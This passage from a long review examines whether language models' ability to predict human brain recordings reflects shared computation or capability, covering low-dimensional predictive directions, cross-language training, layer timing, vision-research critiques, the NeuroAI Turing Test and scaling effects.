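3. Convert the patterns into directions in the activations: A_k = WV_k.
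4. Reduce each word's activations to k numbers, one per direction, and fit a new ridge regression on these numbers.
5. Test the new regression on held-out data, and repeat with larger values of k.

For fMRI, an extra step combines the directions for the four time delays. Paris and Finn then looked for the smallest k at which the score was close to its maximum. Because an average could hide poorly predicted voxels, they required the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the scores each to reach 99% of its maximum. They ignored percentiles that never rose above a correlation of 0.005.

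The tests covered five trained models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, and an untrained GPT-2, using five layers of each. The recordings came from the podcast dataset, LeBel and colleagues' story dataset, and three Brain Treebank patients who watched the film *Cars 2*. In all three datasets, regressions needed only 1–3% as many directions as the layer has dimensions to recover the full score. The podcast dataset needed 20 directions on average, which would be 1.25% of the 1,600 dimensions in a GPT-2 XL layer. The smaller regressions often did better than the full ones, probably because they left out directions that only added noise.

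Each direction can combine every unit in the layer, so this doesn't mean that 1–3% of a model's units produce the score. Paris and Finn compared these directions with those from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the brain recordings. PCA generally needed hundreds of directions to predict the brain as well. The directions that best predict the brain therefore aren't simply those of greatest variation, and much of the variation between words in a language model is of little use for predicting these recordings.

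The directions were largely the same across people. Paris and Finn found them using all but one participant, then used the remaining participant's recordings only to fit the final regression. In the podcast and story datasets, these directions reached their best score with about as few dimensions as directions found with the participant's data included. The difference was larger for *Cars 2*. Directions from one dataset also worked better than PCA on another, but not as well as the second dataset's own directions. A developer who wanted to raise a model's score would therefore need to change only a small, partly predictable part of its activations.

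To learn what the directions contain, Paris and Finn tried to recover known properties of each word from them. In all three datasets, a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to recover from a few of these directions than from the same number of principal components. A word's concreteness was easier to recover only in the fMRI dataset. Across all the properties tested, results from the two electrode datasets correlated fairly well with each other (0.70) but not with those from fMRI (−0.11 and −0.12). The information that earns the score therefore seems to depend on the recording method as well as the model.

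The loudness of the speech was also easier to recover from the brain-predictive directions, although the models received only a transcript. Paris and Finn attribute this to properties of the text that vary with loudness and so help predict responses to sound. Part of a text model's score in the auditory cortex can therefore come from these properties.

The low number of directions could come from limits in the recordings. If noisy electrodes and slow scans can distinguish only a few dozen patterns of response, even a perfect model would need only a few dozen directions to predict them. The language models might also lack other information that the brain uses. Paris and Finn say their analysis can't separate these explanations.

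Paris and Finn also found the low number of directions for the untrained GPT-2, so it isn't a result of learning language. In the story dataset, the untrained model's best layer predicted 316,842 voxels significantly better than chance, compared with 343,213 for the trained GPT-2. The threshold was lenient and the counts don't show how well the models predicted each voxel, but they suggest that some of the directions could reflect simple properties such as word rate.

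### Training on other languages, code and proteins

Changing a model's training data tests more directly whether knowledge of a language earns the score. *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages* trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens each. Some learned from Wikipedia in one of seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean. Others learned from Python code with the comments removed, the human genome, or nested brackets.

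The brain recordings came from people reading the English sentences in Pereira2018, so each model needed an English vocabulary. The researchers gave every model some further training on English that changed only the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input.

After this step, scores did not differ significantly between any two of the natural languages. A model trained mainly on Arabic or Korean predicted English readers' brain activity about as well as one trained on English. The Python model scored slightly lower than most of the natural-language models in the 384-sentence experiment and did not differ significantly from them in the 243-sentence one. The genome and bracket models did better than untrained models only in the 243-sentence experiment.

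In the 384-sentence experiment, the English embeddings raised the scores of the models that had never been trained on language or code. The bracket model's score rose more than sevenfold and the genome model's more than eightfold, while the natural-language models' scores changed by less than 10%. Information about which English word is which therefore raises the score a lot, even when the rest of the network has learned only from brackets.

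However, the test was not very sensitive. In the 384-sentence experiment, only the Arabic and English models scored significantly higher than untrained ones. A model can use sentence length and position whatever data it was trained on. Models trained on different languages may therefore have scored similarly partly because the test can't distinguish good models from mediocre ones. The researchers warn against inferring human-like processing from a high score alone.

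*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. On the 243-sentence experiment, three models trained on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. But the paper doesn't report giving the protein models an English vocabulary, and a vocabulary made for amino acids represents English words poorly. The genome and bracket models also scored very low before they received English embeddings. The result shows that the architecture and training task aren't enough for a high score, but it doesn't show that the network beyond its embeddings has to learn from human language.

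Training language did matter for people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, French or Chinese. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* compares models that received no extra vocabulary training. These are three of the seven models, with each score divided by a noise ceiling:

| Model | Main training language | English listeners | French listeners | Chinese listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
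| LLaMA-2-7B | English, about 90% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese, about 55% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| XLM-R | Many languages | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B have the same architecture and size, so the difference in their scores most likely comes from their training data. The scores can't come only from word rate or position, which are the same for every model that processes a given story. The ceilings came from comparing different listeners, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than as shares of a true maximum.

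The paper also reports that grammatical differences between languages lowered the scores beyond the effect of training data. The drop was 2.3 times steeper in a frontal region associated with syntax than in a temporal region associated with word meaning. This would be consistent with the match between model and brain depending mainly on meaning, which languages share more than grammar. But the evidence is weak because the paper covered only three languages, each recorded by a different institution.

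Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared brain responses in speakers of 21 languages, according to Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026), a summary of their paper in *Nature Neuroscience*. They used multilingual models, which represent similar content in similar ways across languages. Regressions fitted on some languages also predicted responses in others without further fitting. The score must therefore partly reflect something other than the particular words or grammar of one language, most likely shared meaning.

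The results on training data consistently indicate that a model needs a usable representation of the words people read or heard. LLaMA-2-7B had little Chinese in its training data and did poorly with Chinese listeners, while the Arabic and Korean models did well with English readers after learning English embeddings. The results also indicate that much of what a model learns from one human language helps predict the brain activity of people who speak another. It is still unclear how much the model has to learn beyond the words themselves. A good test would be to repeat the English-embedding experiment with natural speech, using contiguous splits and controls for position and word rate.

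## Does a high score show that a model computes as the brain does?

The argument from a high brain score to shared computation has three premises:

1. A model's activations predict brain responses to new language better than simpler features can.
2. They do so because the model and the brain represent language in similar ways.
3. Systems that represent language in similar ways also compute those representations by similar steps.

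If all three premises hold, the model processes language through steps like those in the brain. How well the activations predict brain recordings depends on the controls, and Jia's L-PACT tests did not confirm an advantage for natural speech. But even an excellent score would not settle the other two premises. A layer can contain thousands of features, and Paris and Finn point out that any combination of them may support the prediction. In the June 2026 paper, Jia therefore treats a positive score only as evidence that the activations contain useful information. Claims about how the model organises or computes that information need separate tests.

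### Layer depth and response timing

Researchers can look for shared steps by comparing their order. GPT-2 XL's 48 layers run one after another, while a listener's brain responds to a word over several hundred milliseconds. If the brain goes through similar stages, early layers should best match early brain activity, and late layers later activity.

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, tested this on the podcast ECoG recordings. They chose 93 electrodes in four language-related areas, all of which had responded reliably to individual words in earlier work. For each layer, they fitted regressions at 161 time lags around the start of a word and found the lag with the best predictions. They then correlated these lags with the layers' numbers:

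| Area | Electrodes | Correlation between layer number and best lag |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | No clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

Llama-2, a newer model with 32 layers, gave the same order. GPT-2 XL's middle layers matched brain activity best overall, but early and late layers also predicted activity that the best middle layer did not. The order within the inferior frontal gyrus doesn't seem to come from one part responding before another, because two subregions had almost the same average lag (155 and 152 milliseconds).

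This is better evidence for shared stages than a high score alone, because the regressions do not force the lags into order. However, the correlations are less certain than they look, because each layer changes the one before it fairly little, so the 48 layers are not independent observations. If the information in the layers changes gradually, their best lags will tend to change gradually too. The results for the three areas with a clear order also come from the same patients, podcast and model, and the temporal pole has only six electrodes. The main analysis uses only the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, about a third of the podcast.

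The order could also come from what the layers contain. Representations in early layers stay close to the input word, while late layers prepare a prediction of the next word. Listeners hear that next word later, so late layers might match later brain activity even if the brain doesn't go through similar stages. The order alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Even if the brain and GPT-2 XL went through the same stages, they would carry them out very differently. Each GPT-2 XL layer has its own weights, and activity passes through it once per token. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the same small area matched early layers first and late layers afterwards, so the brain would have to perform the successive steps in the same tissue, perhaps by feeding activity back into it.

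Other researchers disagree about how far the correspondence goes. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) supports the view that models and brains follow a common computational path. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) accepts the match but disputes hierarchical and computational explanations for it.

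### Predicting responses to new words

A regression could also do well by memorising how the brain responds to particular words. In *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024) ruled this out with a stricter test. They used a total of 81 electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus across three patients, and represented the brain's response to each word as a list of 81 numbers, one per electrode. They picked one occurrence of each of 1,100 different words and divided these into ten groups, each from a contiguous stretch of the podcast. They then fitted a regression on nine groups (990 words) and tested whether it could predict the brain's response to the 110 words in the tenth, none of which appeared in the other nine.

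The predictions were significantly better than chance in all three patients and most accurate about 200 milliseconds after a word began. Their accuracy fell to about zero when the researchers paired the test words with the wrong activations. Predictions for electrodes in the precentral gyrus, a neighbouring area that mainly controls movement, were not significant.

The most useful control replaced each test word's activations with those of the most similar training word, which for "monkey" might be "baboon". Predictions got worse, so the regression was not just reproducing the response to the most similar training word. GPT-2 also did better than GloVe, which suggests that context contributed.

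Goldstein and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and the inferior frontal gyrus have "common geometric patterns", meaning that words related in a certain way in the model are related in a corresponding way in the brain. This supports inferring similar representation from prediction, but only for part of the model's activations. A linear regression can stretch some directions in the activations, shrink others and drop the rest, so the relationships in the model and the brain may be quite different before the fitting. Paris and Finn later found that about 20 directions were enough for the full score on the same podcast, which suggests that the regression drops most directions.

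The common patterns could also reflect only broad properties of words. If the brain responds differently to nouns and verbs, or to frequent and rare words, a model that represents these differences could predict responses to new words without resembling the brain in any other way. The nearest-word control makes this less likely, because similar words usually share a part of speech, but it can't exclude every such property.

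### The case for shared principles

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, argue more broadly for similarity between language models and the brain. They attribute the models' success to two principles. The models represent grammar, meaning and everything else about a word in a single pattern of activity across many units. The models also learn these patterns from language in context instead of starting with built-in rules.

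Neuroscientists have found that brain systems for vision, movement and thought use population codes, which spread information across many neurons. Single neurons in language areas also respond to mixtures of linguistic features and are sensitive to context. Nastase and colleagues argue that the brain and language models have therefore arrived at a similar solution to the same learning problem. They also cite recordings of brain activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. Activations from the speech model Whisper predicted this activity far better than phonemes and parts of speech did.

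They don't defend the full argument from a high score to shared computation. A good linear prediction, they write, "does not, alone, demonstrate the brain employs a similar architecture or algorithm". Their claim is about the format of the representations. They also list large differences between the two systems:

- A person would need thousands of years to read the text used to train newer GPT models.
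- A transformer can look up thousands of earlier tokens exactly, while a listener must quickly condense each moment of speech before the next arrives.
- Most language models learn passively from text, while infants act on the world and on other people, and see what happens.
- Brains have rhythms and other activity over time that most text models lack.

The claim about format is plausible, but brain scores support it less than the evidence from neurons does. Phonemes and parts of speech leave out most of what a word means in context, so a language model could predict brain responses better than they do by containing more information, whatever its format. A brain score mostly depends on what information a linear regression can extract, and it can extract similar information from very different formats. Singh and colleagues' 35 yes-or-no answers, for example, predicted fMRI responses better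 than LLaMA's activations did, although a list of separate facts has a very different format from a pattern spread over thousands of units.

### Prediction or useful features?

Many arguments for shared computation are based on the claim that brains and language models match because both predict words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth propose instead that learning to predict words forces a model to discover features that are useful for many language tasks, and that some of these features also help to predict brain activity. Other training tasks could lead to the same features.

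One study compared 97 representations taken from word vectors, language models, translation models and programs that label grammar or names. Brain scores correlated at 0.847 with how well a representation predicted the next word. This result is similar to earlier evidence that brains and language models both predict upcoming words. But brain scores also correlated strongly with a measure of how useful a representation is in general.

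Antonello and Huth calculated this measure by compressing the information specific to each representation into 20 numbers per word, so that larger representations had no advantage. They then tested how well they could reconstruct the other representations from each set of 20 numbers, and ranked the representations by how often each outperformed the others.

The third comparison used only one target, a layer from a model that translates English into German. Representations that were better at reconstructing this layer also had higher brain scores. The same reasoning used for word prediction would suggest that people listening to English podcasts are translating them into German. The correlation with word prediction is therefore poor evidence that the brain's main task is to predict words.

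Antonello and Huth's second argument is that middle layers match brain activity better than late layers in nearly every voxel they examined, although late layers predict words better. A defender of shared prediction can reply that the brain may also have intermediate stages, and that most of its activity reflects them. This is a reasonable reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the simple expectation that better word prediction should go with a better match to the brain. Antonello and Huth accept that the brain may well predict words, and dispute only that brain scores can show it.

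More direct evidence for prediction comes from Goldstein and colleagues' 2022 finding that brain activity contains information about a word before it begins. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes an analysis in which Schönmann and colleagues conclude that the links between words in natural language can explain this without any prediction by the brain. For example, "statue" in "Statue of Liberty" contains information about "liberty", so a regression can link the brain's response to "statue" with the model's activations for "liberty".

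Nastase and colleagues reply that the effect survived the controls in the 2022 study, but they say the question is still under debate. They note that regressions fitted to brain activity before a word begins don't work well on activity after it begins. They think this fits a brain that anticipates a range of possible features instead of one particular word. The result would also fit Schönmann and colleagues' explanation, under which activity before a word mostly reflects earlier words. The timing of these responses therefore can't yet establish that brains and language models share the task of prediction.

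### The same information from different mechanisms

Two systems can reach the same information by different routes. One shopkeeper might keep a running total of the day's sales, while another adds up the receipts at closing time. If their final figures are identical, someone who sees only those figures can't tell who used which method.

Transformers and recurrent networks, for example, use context in different ways, yet GPT-type models had no consistent advantage in Hadidi and colleagues' reanalysis, and recurrent networks scored higher than GPT-2 models in Pasquiou and colleagues' study. If two mechanisms get similar scores, the scores can't show which one the brain uses, if either. Both mechanisms may share something more general with the brain, such as building up a representation of the context, but that is a much weaker conclusion than that a model and the brain follow the same steps.

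Nastase and colleagues note that researchers can recover something like a grammatical structure from a model's activations without that structure driving the model's calculations. Likewise, a model may not use the information in its activations that predicts brain activity.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested this directly with a pattern-completion task. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and had to choose the eighth, here B, while the researchers recorded electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers also gave text versions of the problems to 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

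They then scored each model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's brain score was high if its outputs differed between patterns in the same way as the EEG responses did. For the causal score, they took a head's output from intact problems, inserted it into a scrambled one and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

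The two scores were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.017 across the models and never exceeded 0.077. The researchers also removed heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing heads at random. Removing the most causally important 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than random removal did. For the most brain-like heads, the average extra loss peaked at 13 points, when about a quarter of all heads had been removed.

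The brain-like heads contributed to the task, but the models depended much more on other heads. One group of brain-like heads directed attention to the one symbol that differed from the rest, much as people's eyes did. Removing heads of this kind usually hurt performance less than removing random ones. Pinier and colleagues conclude that the match mostly reflects how a model reads the problem rather than how it solves it.

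The brain scores in this experiment rest on only eight patterns, which form 28 pairs, and noise in such a small comparison would push the correlations towards zero. The result of the removal experiment is harder to explain by noise, because the difference in damage appeared in all 17 models. Still, completing abstract patterns is very different from following a story, and a score for one attention head may behave differently from a score for a whole layer. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with natural speech to know whether the result applies there.

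This approach treats models as experimental subjects, which The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends. Nobody designed the calculations inside a trained language model, so researchers have to discover them, as they would in a mouse or a fruit fly. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) intervene differently, by training models to predict brain activity poorly.

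### Two tests from vision research

Vision researchers use similar regressions, and two of their studies test whether good predictions identify the right model for the right reason.

*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, checks whether the best-fitting model is the correct one. The data came from 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictured objects was the odd one out. The researchers fitted 20 vision models to these judgements, using a linear transformation of each model's activations. Nobody knows which model is closest to the human mind, so they created data for which they did know the answer:

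1. They used one of the fitted models to generate artificial judgements, with about as much variability as people's.
2. They fitted all 20 models to these artificial judgements.
3. They checked whether the model that generated the data also predicted them best.
4. They repeated this with each of the other models as the source.

Even with millions of artificial judgements, the correct model fit best less than 80% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to the linear transformation, which can change the relationships between a model's activations so much that a wrong model fits best.

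The study always included the correct model among its 20 candidates, but no existing language model is likely to be a correct model of the brain. The highest-scoring model may therefore just be the one that a regression can most easily reshape to fit the recordings. But the study used judgements about pictures, and error rates for brain recordings during speech could be higher or lower. Researchers could find out by generating artificial recordings from one language model's activations, adding realistic noise and testing whether that model scores highest.

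In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined which image features account for the score. They used recordings from one of the vision benchmarks that Brain-Score uses to assess how well networks model object recognition. The recordings measure neural activity in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, while the monkeys looked at objects on random backgrounds.

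Malhotra and Bowers fitted the usual regression and tested it on 168 pairs of images that showed the same object in the same position on different backgrounds. The network received either the same image as the monkey or the same object on a different background. When the backgrounds differed, the variance explained fell by more than half in all four networks tested, which suggests that the predictions did not depend only on the object. They argue that a network could in principle predict brain responses perfectly from features that merely tend to occur together with the ones the brain uses.

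Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that the inferior temporal cortex itself responds to more than an object's category. A good model of that area should then also respond to the background, and its predictions should get worse when it is given the wrong one. This is a fair objection to using the result as evidence that the model differs from the brain. But it doesn't justify using the score as a measure of object recognition, because a large part of the score came from something other than the object.

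Position and word rate raise a similar problem for language. The brain may respond to both, so a model that predicts these responses may be correct, but its score is then poor evidence about how it understands sentences. Researchers could test this by playing people one version of a story and giving the model another with the same timing and sentence lengths but different content. The drop in score would show how much the score depends on what the speaker said.

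### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if people can't distinguish its conversation from a human's. Feather and colleagues propose a NeuroAI Turing Test, which requires a model to match people's behaviour and also requires its internal activity to match their brain activity as closely as one person's matches another's.

The researcher first chooses a measure of distance, M, which could come from a regression or from RSA. Two sets of distances then have to be compared:

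between people: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different people i and j

between the model and people: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every person i

Xᵢ is the activity recorded from person i, and Xₘ is the model's activity for the same material. With five participants, there are ten distances between pairs of people and five between the model and a person. The model passes if the two sets of distances do not differ significantly in a statistical test and the model's distances are not systematically larger on average. Feather and colleagues also correct the distances for noise in the recordings and in the fitted mapping.

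The match between people differs from a noise ceiling based on repeated recordings of one person. Suppose a perfect model of one person's responses would score 0.60, and predicting them from another person's brain scores 0.40. A language model that scores 0.36 would reach 60% of the noise ceiling but 90% of the match between people. Feather and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. They find that models reach about 90% of the match between people on some common vision benchmarks, which leaves little room to separate better models from worse ones. In other cases, including an RSA comparison with fMRI responses to sound, models are still clearly below the match between people.

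The proposal's main advantage is that it gives researchers a stated target instead of a ranking in which some model always comes first. Passing would show that, on one set of recordings and by one measure, a model differs from people no more than people differ from each other. If a model failed, differences between individual brains could not be the only reason, because the target already allows for them.

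But a model could pass because the comparison is weak. With few participants, the statistical test can miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't prove similarity. A better rule would require researchers to show that any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance. Maier and colleagues also found that regressions predicting one person's recording from other people's can underestimate the match between people, which makes the test easier to pass. In ECoG, every patient has electrodes in different places, and two patients may match poorly for that reason alone.

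Feather and colleagues say that each measure creates a different test, so a model could pass with a flexible regression and fail with RSA. They recommend the strictest measure that suits the scientific question. Simple features remain a problem with any measure. Two people listening to the same story both respond to its loudness and pace, which contributes to the match between them. A model could get much of the way to the target by predicting only the responses to loudness and pace.

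The behavioural half makes the complete test much harder to pass. Feather and colleagues say that a model with superhuman abilities would not count as brain-like, because its behaviour would distinguish it from a human. A language model that can discuss any advanced scientific topic would therefore fail, however well its activations matched brain activity. Feather and colleagues allow researchers to test a model of a single brain area without the behavioural requirement, and researchers would most likely test a language model this way.

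Even if a model's activity correlated with a listener's brain recordings as highly as another listener's recordings do, this would not show that the model computes as the brain does. The correlation between two listeners' recordings is only a small part of the evidence that they process speech in similar ways. They also have the same kind of brain, which developed in a similar way. The model shares none of that background, so researchers would still need to intervene in it to find out whether the activity that matches the brain has the same function in the model as in the brain.

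## Does a higher score mean a more capable model?

Larger language models usually do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and several groups have found that they also predict brain recordings better. But a higher brain score doesn't reliably indicate a more capable model. Part of the rise in scores comes from larger models giving the regression more numbers to predict from, and scores often stop rising while models are still becoming more capable.

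### Scores and model size

In 2023, Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth scored text models of up to 175 billion parameters on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They found that scores rose with the logarithm of model size:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(N)

N is the number of parameters, and a and b are fitted constants, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, b, to the score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews this study along with 24 others. It reports that scores also rose with the amount of training data and with performance on other tasks, but that widening layers without improving the model could lower scores.

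Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found a similar relationship in people listening to *The Little Prince* (*fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, 2024). They averaged the recordings of 49 English speakers and scored 28 models with 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters, always testing on a ten-minute part of the audiobook not used for fitting. In the most reliable quarter of voxels, the average correlation rose from about 0.40 for the smallest models to about 0.46 for the largest, roughly 0.03 for each tenfold increase in size. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the logarithm of size. Smaller sets of models gave the same pattern for French and Chinese listeners.

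On the podcast ECoG recordings, scores also rise with model size but level off at about 7 billion parameters. This may be because a 30-minute podcast contains too few examples of the rarer patterns that only the largest models learn.

Size is only a rough guide to ability. OPT-13B does worse on various language tests than Mistral-7B, which has about half as many parameters. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier therefore also compared brain scores with perplexity and with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage. Among the ten models with more than 3 billion parameters, brain scores no longer correlated significantly with size (0.30), but they did with HellaSwag scores (0.83) and perplexity (−0.86).

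This is some of the best evidence that, among competent models, more capable ones get higher brain scores, and it comes from natural speech. But the ten models' scores differ by only about 0.02. The older OPT models also did worse than recent ones such as Mistral and Qwen, which differ from them in training data and design as well as ability. Ten models are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

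### Do wider layers explain the rise?

Larger models usually have wider layers, which give the regression more predictors. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 activations per layer, and Mistral-7B has 4,096. Extra predictors can raise a score even if they contain nothing a model has learned. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier gave every word in the story its own fixed list of random numbers, and lists of 1,024 numbers predicted the recordings better than lists of 300. Because a word has the same list each time it appears, the regression can learn how the brain tends to respond to it, and longer lists make the words easier to tell apart. When the researchers drew new random numbers for every occurrence of a word, scores stayed close to zero.

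*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) measures how much of the rise in scores with model size remains after controlling for width. The study first tested 25 trained models, whose last layers have between 768 and 9,216 activations. Scores rose significantly with size on three of five datasets: Pereira2018 and two collections of reading times. They did not rise significantly on the only dataset with spoken stories, which contains fMRI recordings from 78 people.

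The researchers then took Pythia models of different sizes and compared each trained model with an untrained copy:

gain from training = r_trained − r_untrained

The trained and untrained copies of a model have equally wide layers, so subtracting the untrained copy's score should remove any advantage that comes from width. The untrained models' scores also rose significantly with size on every dataset except the spoken stories, where they rose significantly at only one of four layer depths. The gain from training shrank as models grew and reached about zero at a few billion parameters on most datasets.

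The gain from training can shrink even if larger models contain no less information about language. An untrained model's activations still depend on which words it receives and in what order, so a very wide untrained model can predict much of the brain activity that a trained one predicts, leaving less for training to add. The analysis also limits the conclusion. For the spoken stories, it used a single regression for all the brain regions, so it could not give each region its own weights. Lin and colleagues also split Pereira2018 the same way as the 2021 study, so leakage may have raised the untrained models' scores.

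Other ways of controlling for width give different answers:

| Control | Recordings | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the score of an untrained copy (Lin and colleagues) | Reading times, written sentences and spoken stories | The gain from training shrinks, to about zero on most datasets |
| Use 128 units from every model (AlKhamissi and colleagues) | Five brain datasets, three of them from reading | The average score falls between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters |
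| Reduce every layer to 50 principal components | Podcast ECoG | Larger models still score higher, but all scores are lower |
| Compare the brain's two hemispheres (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier) | *The Little Prince* | Larger trained models increasingly predict the left hemisphere better than the right |

Each of the first three controls has a weakness. A set of 128 units is a smaller share of a larger model, and the larger model may spread useful information over more units. However, the ranking hardly depended on the number of units. Principal components can miss the directions that best predict the brain recordings.

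The comparison of hemispheres is harder to explain by width. The smallest models predicted both hemispheres about equally well, while the largest predicted the left one better, which is the dominant side for language in about 90% of people. The difference between the hemispheres correlated at 0.89 with the logarithm of model size. A wider layer offers the regression the same extra predictors for both hemispheres, and in untrained models the difference did not grow with size. The left-hemisphere recordings are somewhat more reliable, but dividing the scores by a measure of reliability did not remove the effect. Larger trained models must therefore have learned something that helps to predict the left hemisphere in particular. (The main result comes from averaged recordings. Among five listeners whom the researchers analysed separately, the effect was significant across the whole brain in three.)

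Width probably explains much of why larger models score higher on written sentences and reading times. For spoken stories, there is better evidence that larger models score higher because of what they have learned, at least up to a few billion parameters.

### How scores change during training

Comparing different models mixes the effects of ability with those of size, design and training data. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by following the same models through training. They used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, and scored each at 34 checkpoints (saved copies), from untrained to fully trained. They scored 128 units per model against responses in the brain's language network from five datasets, Pereira2018, Fedorenko2016, Tuckute2024, Blank2014 and Narratives.

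Brain-alignment scores stayed near the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens of training. They then rose sharply, peaked between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or fell. Models of very different sizes followed almost the same curve. At least 97% of the training came after the peak, and the models kept gaining knowledge and reasoning ability during that time.

The researchers compared this curve with two kinds of ability. Formal competence is command of the rules of a language. They measured it with two benchmarks, BLiMP and SyntaxGym. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. SyntaxGym is a set of 31 tests of syntax. Functional competence is the ability to use language together with knowledge, reasoning and social understanding.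 They measured it with six tests of world knowledge, common sense, and reasoning about physical and social situations. They left the three smallest models out of this comparison because they did no better than chance on many of the functional tests.

To compare formal and functional competence, AlKhamissi and colleagues fitted a regression with a single weight that predicted the brain score at each checkpoint from the test results. Formal competence was the significantly better predictor. Results on the grammar tests rose early and then levelled off, much like the brain scores, while results on the functional tests kept improving.

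The researchers conclude that formal competence drives the rise in brain scores. The timing is consistent with this, but a model learns many things during its first few billion tokens, including what common words mean and which words tend to occur together, and any of these could follow a similar curve. Brain scores also began to rise before results on the grammar tests. The researchers suggest that gradual progress doesn't show up on these tests because each answer is scored only as right or wrong. But we would also expect an early rise if word meaning accounts for most of the brain score, as Kauf and colleagues concluded.

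The experiment is better evidence about reading than about listening. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged normalised scores over the five datasets. The two with spoken stories contribute little to that average, only 7% of the total for the last version of SmolLM2-360M. A steady improvement in predicting responses to speech could therefore be invisible in the average.

The checkpoints for SmolLM2-360M cover a longer stretch of training, from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Its brain score moved between 0.47 and 0.54 without a clear trend, and its grammar results stayed at about 0.80. The researchers present this as confirmation, but the model's average on the functional tests rose only from 0.52 to 0.57. That improvement is so small that these checkpoints are a weak test of whether brain scores rise with ability.

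Other evidence suggests that a model needs little training to reach a high score on Pereira2018. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 100 million words, an amount a child might plausibly hear, scored almost as high as models trained on billions. However, the Pythia models had hardly improved by 128 million tokens. Hosseini's models may have gone through their smaller text several times, which would let them learn more from each word.

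AlKhamissi and colleagues also tracked the correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction during training. Both improved together for about the first 2 billion tokens. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting words, but the correlation weakened.

They found a similar change with reading times. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so a model that reads as people do should find the same words surprising. For each word in the Futrell2018 stories, the researchers calculated the model's surprise:

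surprise = −log p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word before seeing it. They correlated these values with the average time 180 readers spent on each word. Early in training, this correlation rose along with the brain score. Later it disappeared, and in the larger models it became negative. A likely reason is that language models become better than people at predicting the next word, so they predict words well that still slow readers down. A model's brain score can therefore stay about the same while its predictions become less like a human reader's.

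### Small and compressed models

In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) asked how small a model can be before its brain score drops. They used Deniz and colleagues' fMRI recordings of nine people listening to *Moth* stories, with ten stories for fitting and one for testing. The models, from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 families, had about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The scores are normalised and come from each model's best layer.

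In all three families, the model with 3 billion parameters did as well as the largest one:

| Family | 1 or 1.5 billion | 7 or 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | −0.073 | −0.028 | 0.000 |
| LLaMA | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

The figures are differences from the 3-billion-parameter model of the same family, which scored 0.923 for Qwen2.5 and 0.929 for LLaMA. All the drops for the smallest models are statistically significant. Among the larger models, only the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differs significantly from the 3-billion one, and it scores lower. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5 when the nine people read the stories instead of hearing them.

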